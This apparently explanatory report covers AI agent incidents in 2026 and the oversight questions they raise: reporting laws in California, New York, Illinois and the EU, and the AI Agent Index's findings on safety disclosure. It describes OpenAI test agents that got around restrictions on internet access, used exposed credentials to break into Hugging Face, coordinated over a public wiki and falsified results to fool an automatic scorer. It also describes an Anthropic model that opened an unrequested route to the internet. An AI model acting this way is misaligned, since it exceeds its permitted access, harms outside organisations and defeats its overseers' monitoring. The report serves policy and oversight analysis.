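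The agents' written reasoning could have helped, because they often stated their plans openly in it. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read such reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the break-in.

Knowing the outcome makes it easy to overrate the early signals. Stopping the test on 27 June might also have achieved little by itself, since OpenAI interrupted its tests in July and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to find out why the agents were writing to each other.

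### What OpenAI admits and what it changed

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In an accompanying article published the same day, it went slightly further, saying that the signals "should have" done so and that the incident "should never have occurred".

The company removed the shared credential from new research work on 5 and 6 July, before the break-in. Afterwards it cut back its research agents' access to the internet and shut down the internal model that had led the attack. It also paused a major form of training for its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

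Other changes deal with the missed warnings. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this form of training or in a test. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a test.

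On 27 June, the on-call staff established that the activity was real but let it continue. The new 30-minute rule requires a pause when an alert of the highest severity proves real, so it would have required one that day if the alert had been graded that high. The rule's effect will depend largely on how OpenAI grades alerts, because messages between agents might still look minor.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so detecting the same incident is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. In October 2026, METR published a separate review of how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and reported gaps.

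OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' actions. The test agents ran without the standard instructions, filters and reviewing models that customers' agents have. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. In the runs it checked, its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

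Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim, but they too think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. The argument should somewhat reassure companies that use OpenAI's agents with those protections on. It should reassure outsiders such as Hugging Face less, because OpenAI never meant to sell the model that led the attack and had tested it without the protections. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and a flag is useful only if it blocks the action or somebody responds to it.

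### Private data that nobody gave the agents

OpenAI's agents obtained Hugging Face's private data by breaking in, whereas an employer or an employee had granted Copilot, Cowork and OpenClaw their access.

That difference changes where an investigation can start. A hospital that suspects a former clerk can list the files her account could open and check each one. A list of what OpenAI had allowed its agents to open would not have included anything private at Hugging Face, so investigators had to use traces on several companies' systems to work out what the agents had reached.

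OpenAI had tried to keep its internal agents off the open internet, but they got around that restriction and then used Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online. Narrow permissions still help because they give an agent less to start from, but a deployer cannot assume that an agent has stayed within them.

The organisation whose data is at risk may have no connection with the agent. The recruitment firm in the earlier example knew which developer to ask for a transcript. Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack but did not know whose agents had carried it out, so it had nobody to ask. Other companies could be in the same position. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said since July that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

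Hugging Face learned that the agents were OpenAI's four days after its public disclosure. An alert the agents had set off at OpenAI helped identify them. In the DSEWiki case, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own three months after the moderator's first clean-up.

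## Incident-reporting laws: what regulators were entitled to know

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the companies behind the most capable AI models to file incident reports, which notify a regulator that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. It is doubtful whether any of these laws covered the two OpenAI incidents of 2026. California had required developers to report serious incidents for more than six months when OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that the company had no duty to report the break-in.

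### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar but do not apply until 2027. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires incident reporting, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines.

| Law | In force | Who must report | To whom | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
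| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | Frontier developers | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe the incident occurred |
| Article 55 and code, EU | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | European AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |

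*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley, gives the New York deadline. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the Illinois one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out the European limits.

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. California and Illinois require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of the state laws applies to a deployer that only uses somebody else's model, so the hospital that searched Copilot's log and the recruitment firm whose agent revealed a candidate's cancer treatment would not have to report anything under these laws.

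Developers must report "critical safety incidents". California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
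4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must happen outside a test designed to elicit it.

California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold as 100 people, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended law uses California's definition.

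SB 53's list of reportable incidents does not include leaks of personal data. The law counts losses of intangible property, so a theft of confidential files could in principle amount to catastrophic harm, but only if the loss exceeded $1 billion.

### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

In the month the break-in became public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared it with these definitions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the financial damage appeared limited, so only the deception clause could apply, and an incident has to meet every condition in that clause.

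The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and public reports in July did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

In late August, Wijk and colleagues reported evidence of concealment: some agents had falsified recorded results, apparently to fool the automatic scorer. A lawyer could argue that the scorer is part of the developer's monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the scorer was meant to mark answers, and that the agents were wrong about what it checked.

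The clause also excludes tests, but only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. ExploitGym measured hacking ability, not whether models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it states that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

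KQED describes a test at Anthropic that comes closer to the exclusion. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

The hardest condition to meet is a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of mass harm. However, the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had done both. The deception clause requires evidence of increased risk, not actual damage. Whether the increase was "material" is open to judgement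 because SB 53 does not define the word.

California's officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He said this before Wijk and colleagues published their finding about falsified results. A spokesperson for the office later said SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

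OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports. A company that wanted to stay silent could have used the same legal doubts to justify not reporting. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and if it doesn't report one, the state may have nothing to check. At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

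Even a mandatory report might have given the state little information. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list other things a regulator would want to know, including how the company detected the breach, how quickly it warned those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI had seen a similar incident in May but first described it publicly in August. A report that covered only the four required items could have omitted the May incident.

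### European rules and unreleased models

The EU's rules are broader in some respects. According to Kodama and Chen, they normally apply to any company that has used at least 10^25 calculations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's threshold. The code of practice requires companies to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, so a serious leak of personal data could fall under the fifteen-day limit.

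The reports must also contain much more than California's. They must include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and the five-day reporting limit does not depend on deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence on 20 July. If the limit applied and started that day, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July.

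But the reporting duty in Article 55 of the AI Act may not have applied. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Article 55 likewise applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and nearly all the agents involved used a model it never meant to release.

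The other agents weaken this argument somewhat because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe in July, it was testing the model after release. The Commission would then have to decide whether a small share of the agents was enough to make the whole incident reportable. Küsters treats the affected model as unreleased and does not discuss this possibility.

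SB 53 covers incidents during a company's internal use of a model, but its definitions exclude most security breaches. The European code covers serious breaches, but perhaps only when the model is on the market. The Hugging Face incident was a breach carried out mostly by an unreleased model, so neither clearly required a report.

### OpenAI's report on the German wiki

In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki on which its agents had exchanged messages. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, refused to say when OpenAI had sent it, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on reporting by Reuters. He said that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

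The filing date would help show whether the regulator learned of the incident before the public did. OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks when the company confirmed the incident on 5 September. If OpenAI filed during those weeks, it told the Commission before it told the public. If it filed afterwards, the AI Office may have first learned about the wiki from the researchers or the press.

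Knowing the report's date might not be enough to determine whether it was late. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The code does set such deadlines, but none clearly applied, because TNW notes that the agents stole nothing from the wiki and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the report was meant to fulfil, or whether the agents ran on a model that was on the market. OpenAI may have filed the report without accepting that it was required to.

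Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that provide general-purpose models, including for supplying incomplete information. The largest possible fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's yearly turnover worldwide, whichever is higher. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and Illinois will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The last known posts on the wiki date from early July, before the Commission gained this power, but any delay in reporting them may have continued into August. The Commission had announced no enforcement step when it confirmed the report, though Regnier said it remained in close contact with OpenAI.

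### Incidents that the company does not notice

Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72-hour period will begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. So a developer that monitors its agents closely will have to report sooner than one that monitors them badly, and a developer that never notices an incident will not have to report it. During the tests that led to the break-in, OpenAI had no automated monitor reading the agents' reasoning, and Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first.

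More monitoring would not fully solve this. Küsters argues that finding a suspicious passage in one transcript afterwards is much easier than raising a useful alarm while millions of transcripts accumulate. A law that relies on discovery also depends on staff understanding what they have found. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert in June but let the test continue.

The state laws also let the public report incidents. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes such a channel in SB 315, and the California and New York laws include one too. But neither the moderator of the German wiki nor Hugging Face could tell whose agents they were dealing with. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

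Other companies' disclosures suggest that incidents like OpenAI's were more common than was publicly known. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Within days, Meta and Anthropic revealed similar incidents, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 did not cover those cases either, Mission Local reports. Both companies came forward only after OpenAI did, so they might not have disclosed their incidents if OpenAI had stayed silent.

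### Confidential summaries of internal risks

SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Because this duty does not depend on an incident, the state could learn of a problem before anyone is harmed.

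The public cannot find out whether it did so in 2026. The state may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know. The law's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also exempts the summaries from California's public-records law. It lets officials pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such state restrictions because information about internal models is especially likely to matter for national security, where the federal government has more expertise.

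The summaries may not contain much anyway. They concern catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave out an agent that reads confidential files without permission if the developer doesn't see how this could lead to mass harm. Arnold and Llerena also warn that requiring companies to report assessments can encourage them to do fewer or weaker ones, unless the law sets a minimum standard. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess internal risks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers can be fined for not following their framework, but they write it themselves.

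From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report may well omit the Hugging Face break-in, because officials decided it did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

### How far outsiders depend on OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from the two companies involved and from researchers OpenAI invited. Those researchers agreed not to investigate how OpenAI had handled the warnings. Members of Congress have demanded important records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

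Employees could tell outsiders more, but whistleblower rules protect them only if they go to certain people. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with suitable authority. Kodama and Chen describe a similar promise in the European code, which covers information given to the competent authorities. METR, which supplied two of the three invited researchers, is a private non-profit organisation, so an employee who spoke only to METR might not be protected by either.

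### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, and safety or security failures, even when nobody has been harmed. Deception or loss of control would be sufficient but no longer necessary to require a report. They argue that a regulator often needs a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone, so the law should not require a company to establish deception first.

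The message board at OpenAI shows what a duty to report near misses might have achieved. On-call staff linked the board to a hacking test after the alert on 27 June. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to that discovery, the state would have received a notice by 12 July, while the break-in was under way. Under a 72-hour deadline, the notice would have arrived by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in began. State officials might have missed its importance, as OpenAI's own staff did. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing, and might have asked why they were doing it.

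Deciding what counts as a near miss is difficult. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report in which models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If companies had to report every attempt, they could overwhelm a small state office with trivial notices. A narrower rule might cover only agents that enter a system or reach the internet without permission. It would have applied to OpenAI's agents in May, but not to an agent that faked a screenshot to pass a coding task.

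For less urgent matters, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which METR has also supported because companies would not have to rush their assessments before a release. When an incident is still under way, the company could send a brief notice first and a full account later, so that engineers would not have to prepare a detailed report within days, when they may still be trying to stop the attack. But periodic reports would come too late to warn a victim, so they could not replace rapid notices for break-ins at other companies.

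Trade secrets are a stronger argument against publication than against reporting to a regulator. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public-records requests and lets companies redact the documents they publish. Security is a more serious concern, since a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. OpenAI told the maker of its shared software service about such a flaw on 6 July, and an attacker who obtained an incident report with the same details could have used them against other customers.

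A wider reporting duty could also discourage useful tests. OpenAI switched off safeguards for ExploitGym to see what its models could do. A company that expects trouble with regulators after each bad result may run less demanding tests, or none. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reporting risks by looking for them less carefully. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Anonymity makes sense for a test that harmed nobody, but an anonymous report would have been of little use to Hugging Face, which needed to know whose agents had attacked it.

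Regulators would also need the power to ask follow-up questions. Under SB 53, a developer may amend its first report if it learns more but does not have to, and the reporting section gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand more detail. Arnold and Llerena recommend investigative powers because officials often cannot know which details matter until after a serious incident. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. Küsters suggests that the European Commission clarify, through the code, guidance or a separate channel, how companies should report incidents in tests before release.

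Audits could partly address the problem of companies judging their own incidents. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they complied with SB 315. An auditor could find an incident that a developer should have reported, but would have to use the same four definitions that left it unclear whether the Hugging Face case had to be reported.

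### OpenAI's request and California's next steps

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to TNW, the company had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and supported SB 53 only after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would bring sensitive information into the law, which does not currently address it. The duty to monitor would make it harder for companies to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

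The definition fits the Hugging Face break-in closely but would probably exclude the wiki, which anyone could edit and which held nothing confidential. It might also exclude the agents' theft of credentials from OpenAI's own systems, because no other organisation owned those systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal security controls.

Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to lawmakers. He also found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Business Insider's Pranav Dixit read the request more cynically, as a way for OpenAI to advertise how powerful its unreleased models are and take credit for restraint. The company's motives matter less than the wording that legislators choose, and a definition based so closely on one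 incident could easily fail to cover the next one.

California's legislative session was in its final days when OpenAI made the request, and TNW reported doubts that any amendment could pass in time. In September Newsom signed a different law, which creates a system for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. On 18 September he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), in which he told state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order mentions the certification law and refers to agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), the order revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed in 2024, including the idea of a "kill switch" to shut a model down.

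SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. His claim is hard to test because the bill never took effect, and he was running for Congress when he made it.

California was still working on its rules in November. On November 10, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the state would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that the problem remained unsolved. Eight days later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

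New York may be able to broaden its definitions without another vote of its legislature, because the RAISE Act lets the new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules. Until legislators or regulators broaden the definitions, a developer whose agents repeat the Hugging Face break-in in 2027 will have to report it in New York and Illinois within 72 hours only if the developer concludes that the incident qualifies.

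## The AI Agent Index: what developers tell the public

Incident reports go to a regulator after something has gone wrong, but an employer deciding whether to give an agent access to its mailboxes needs information earlier, and often has only what the developer has published. The AI Agent Index is a public database of that information. Its latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It found plenty of information about what the agents can do and much less about how anyone had tested their safety.

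### How the researchers chose and checked the entries

Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidate agents by searching with AI models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, make changes on a computer and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills, and it needed some prominence, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

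These rules exclude most of the agents in the earlier cases. OpenAI's internal agents were not public products, and OpenClaw's popularity surged only after the cutoff. Among Microsoft's products, the researchers focused on agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, not the ready-made Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Four fields hold the figures used to select agents. The others cover the product, the company, the technical design, the user's control, how the agent interacts with websites and other software, and safety. "None found" means the researchers found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed that something was absent.

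One field rates each agent's autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user and agent plan and work together, and at level 3 the agent takes the lead but consults the user. A level 4 agent involves the user only when it hits an obstacle or needs approval, and at level 5 the user can only watch. Most agents span several levels, depending on their settings and the task.

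Seven of the researchers divided the fields among themselves, with one person judging each field for every agent. A colleague reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They then had an AI model look for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. They did not test how the agents behaved.

The AI Agent Index sent the companies their draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded at all, and only four of 30 gave substantive comments. The holidays fell within this period and may have reduced the response rate.

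### How much is missing

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The share was 56% for the eight safety fields, and it varied by type of agent.

| | Chat agents | Browser agents | Enterprise agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the index | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Example | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity's Comet | Salesforce's Agentforce |
| Usual autonomy | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 1–2 while a customer designs the agent, 3–5 in use |
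| Safety fields with no public information | 44% | 60% | 66% |

The percentages come from the revised paper. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, ranked browser agents last, with 64% of their safety fields empty, compared with 63% for enterprise agents. The index includes only five browser agents, so a few changed entries can reverse the order. Chat agents did clearly better in both sets of figures.

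The safety field for known incidents makes developers look slightly worse than they are, because the researchers apparently counted "None found" as missing information, although it may simply mean that nothing has happened. ChatGPT Agent's entry has information in the other seven safety fields, yet the paper names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the only one with all eight. Dropping the incident field would lower the overall share of missing information only from 56% to about 54%, so the main finding holds. The field can also make a developer look better than it is. Manus has information in just one safety field, presumably the one for incidents, because it is among the eight agents with known security problems.

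The AI Agent Index found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the other seven, it names only three with documented outside tests: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The developers of some of the remaining four may mention outside tests without publishing the findings.

The most autonomous agents are not much better documented. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". It reports that developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four, which also have their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

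The count of four may be too high. Claude Code's entry cites a section on agents in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name in the AI Agent Index's list of 30 products. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two dedicated cards, those for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Developers publish security certificates more often than safety test results. HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relations, holds several certificates for its Breeze agents. It also names the firm that tested its defences against intruders, but publishes neither the methods nor the results. A certificate can reassure buyers about how the company protects its systems, but it does not measure how often an agent sends a customer's file to the wrong person.

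### Why a report on a model does not cover the agent

Most agents in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish long safety reports. Those reports don't necessarily cover every product built on the models. Leon Staufer, the lead author, said in Cambridge's announcement that the behaviour that matters for safety emerges "from the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself".

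With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, OpenAI trains and tests the model, HubSpot adds instruction templates and connects the model to business data, and the customer chooses the tools and what starts the agent. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without it. OpenAI cannot test set-ups that HubSpot's customers have not yet created. HubSpot cannot foresee every use either, and its customers cannot inspect the model.

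These later choices can greatly change the risk. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the production set-up could make a model far less likely to attack computer systems. A report based on tests without that set-up would greatly overstate the product's danger, while a report based on tests with the protections would understate the danger of a customer's version that lacked them.

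OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product, an agent that can use a remote browser, run code in a terminal with limited network access, and reach outside sources such as Google Drive. Such a card can still go out of date. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* says in one field that OpenAI disabled memory at launch, but in another it lists chat history and stored memories among the things the agent can use. If OpenAI added memory later, its launch tests may not show what the agent does with a medical detail saved during an earlier task.

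*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners want "agent cards" for this reason. A model card describes fairly stable facts, such as a model's purpose and training data. An agent card would also list the tools and other systems the agent works with, state its level of autonomy, and give evidence that it has no more access than it needs. The developer could fill in only part of the card, because the deployer decides which mailbox or folder the agent may open.

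### Access, records and identification

The index has no field specifically for sensitive information, but several fields are relevant to it. The table uses index entries to compare ChatGPT Agent with Comet, Copilot Agents, Gemini Enterprise, Glean Agents and Agentforce. For the enterprise products, the autonomy level is for the finished agent.

| Agent | Data it can reach | Autonomy | Approval during a task | What users can see of its work |
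|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Websites and connected sources | 2–4 | For some steps, such as paying | Reasoning and all actions |
| Comet | Whatever the user opens in the browser | 4–5 | "Not applicable" | Reasoning and all actions |
| Copilot Agents | E-mails, chats and files | 2–4 | Asks for confirmation, but less in more autonomous uses | Unclear |
| Gemini Enterprise | Gmail, Google Drive and other connected tools | 3–5 | "None" | Summary of reasoning |
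| Glean Agents | A company's internal data | 5 | "None found" | Detailed reasoning, with replay |
| Agentforce | Company data the customer connects | 3–4 | Can ask for approval | "None found" |

Perplexity advertises Comet for "wrangling inboxes" and keeping up with finances, and the researchers never saw it stop to ask for approval. Comet still shows its user everything it does, as does ChatGPT Agent, which is less autonomous. An agent can therefore be highly autonomous and still let a user who is watching see what it does.

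The index is less helpful to an employer who is investigating a complaint weeks later and needs a stored record. Ten of the 30 agents show detailed actions along with their reasoning, and six show only summarised reasoning. The index has no field for how long the supplier keeps this material or whether the deployer can download it. The recruitment firm whose agent revealed a candidate's cancer treatment would have needed to know both before buying the agent.

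The index can also miss records that exist. Agentforce's entry lists "None found" for monitoring of both individual tasks and overall use. But in November 2025, before the index's cutoff, Salesforce announced tools, already available to customers, that log users' requests, the agent's replies, its reasoning steps and the checks on its output. Microsoft likewise documents records for Copilot Studio agents that include the caller's name and network address, the request and the reply. A buyer who sees "None found" should therefore ask the supplier whether the records exist.

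For 21 of the 30 agents, the AI Agent Index found no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Seven developers' products use a stable label and published network addresses that let websites recognise the agent, but six agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests with a digital key that websites could check, which is one way to make agents identifiable. By August 2026 more agents did so, according to *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultant's briefing. But Loosemore warns that agents working inside a customer's own browser or app may still look exactly like the customer.

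### Microsoft's entry in detail

The entry for Copilot Agents shows what an employer could learn from the index before letting such an agent read company e-mail. It states that the agents run on changing models, including GPT-4 and Claude, and can act within Microsoft's office programs. Administrators can follow usage in a control centre. The eight safety fields contain the following:

| Safety field | What the researchers recorded |
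|---|---|
| Guardrails | None found |
| Isolation from other systems | None found |
| Risks evaluated | Attempts to bypass the model's rules, harmful content and unfounded answers |
| Internal test results | Microsoft reports extensive testing but does not publish the findings on its public page |
| Outside testing | Microsoft commissions it, including simulated break-ins |
| Benchmark results | None found |
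| Programme for reporting flaws | Yes |
| Known incidents | A flaw that could have let an attacker obtain information |

Five of the eight fields contain information, which is better than average. But the evaluations and tests cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the ready-made assistant, not the agents that customers build, so counting filled fields makes the documentation look more relevant than it is. Microsoft directs readers to its Service Trust Portal for the detailed findings, so a customer may be able to learn more than the entry contains.

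The entry also omits the gaps in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log. These gaps were public by then but had no CVE number, unlike the flaw the entry lists.

Microsoft's *Application Card* for Copilot Studio comes closer to what the researchers were looking for, because it describes the application and distinguishes Microsoft's own models from other companies' models. The card is undated and may be newer than the index.

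### Why companies hold details back

The researchers promised the companies confidentiality, so any explanation the companies gave for missing test results remains private. The paper includes only one developer's argument, which is about how agents should behave on the web. Perplexity contends that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow the instructions that websites publish for automated crawlers. Staufer and colleagues respond that this takes control away from the websites, which may have no relationship with the developer and no way to negotiate. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

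Security is a more plausible reason for withholding test results, because a list of an agent's weaknesses would help an attacker. The researchers considered this danger in their own work and decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed it, since they used only public information and reported no new flaws. That reasoning does not fully apply to a developer's unpublished tests, which may well contain new flaws. But a company can publish which risks it tested and how often the agent failed without explaining how to repeat an attack.

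Some companies may share more with customers under contract than they publish. Glean, for instance, has policies on data management and incident response but restricts access to them. An agent with a sparse entry may therefore be well protected, and its customers may know that. A full entry doesn't mean that an agent is safe, either. Claude Code has the most complete safety information in the index, and its entry includes a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers used AI.

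Private disclosure works for a customer with the bargaining power to demand it, but it does nothing for the job candidate whose diagnosis an agent passed on, because he has no contract with the supplier. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should decide what to publish by asking who will read it and what decisions it will inform. Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

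Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be necessary. However, more documents would not fully solve the problem. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers OpenAI invited to study the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify.

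### Earlier and later surveys

The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents and similarly found that developers gave ample information about abilities and uses but little about safety. The newer edition covers only 30 agents because the selection criteria were stricter, not because the market shrank. The earlier edition included agents from academic groups, which answered the researchers' questions more often than companies did. Only nine fields stayed the same between editions, so their results cannot show whether developers have become more open.

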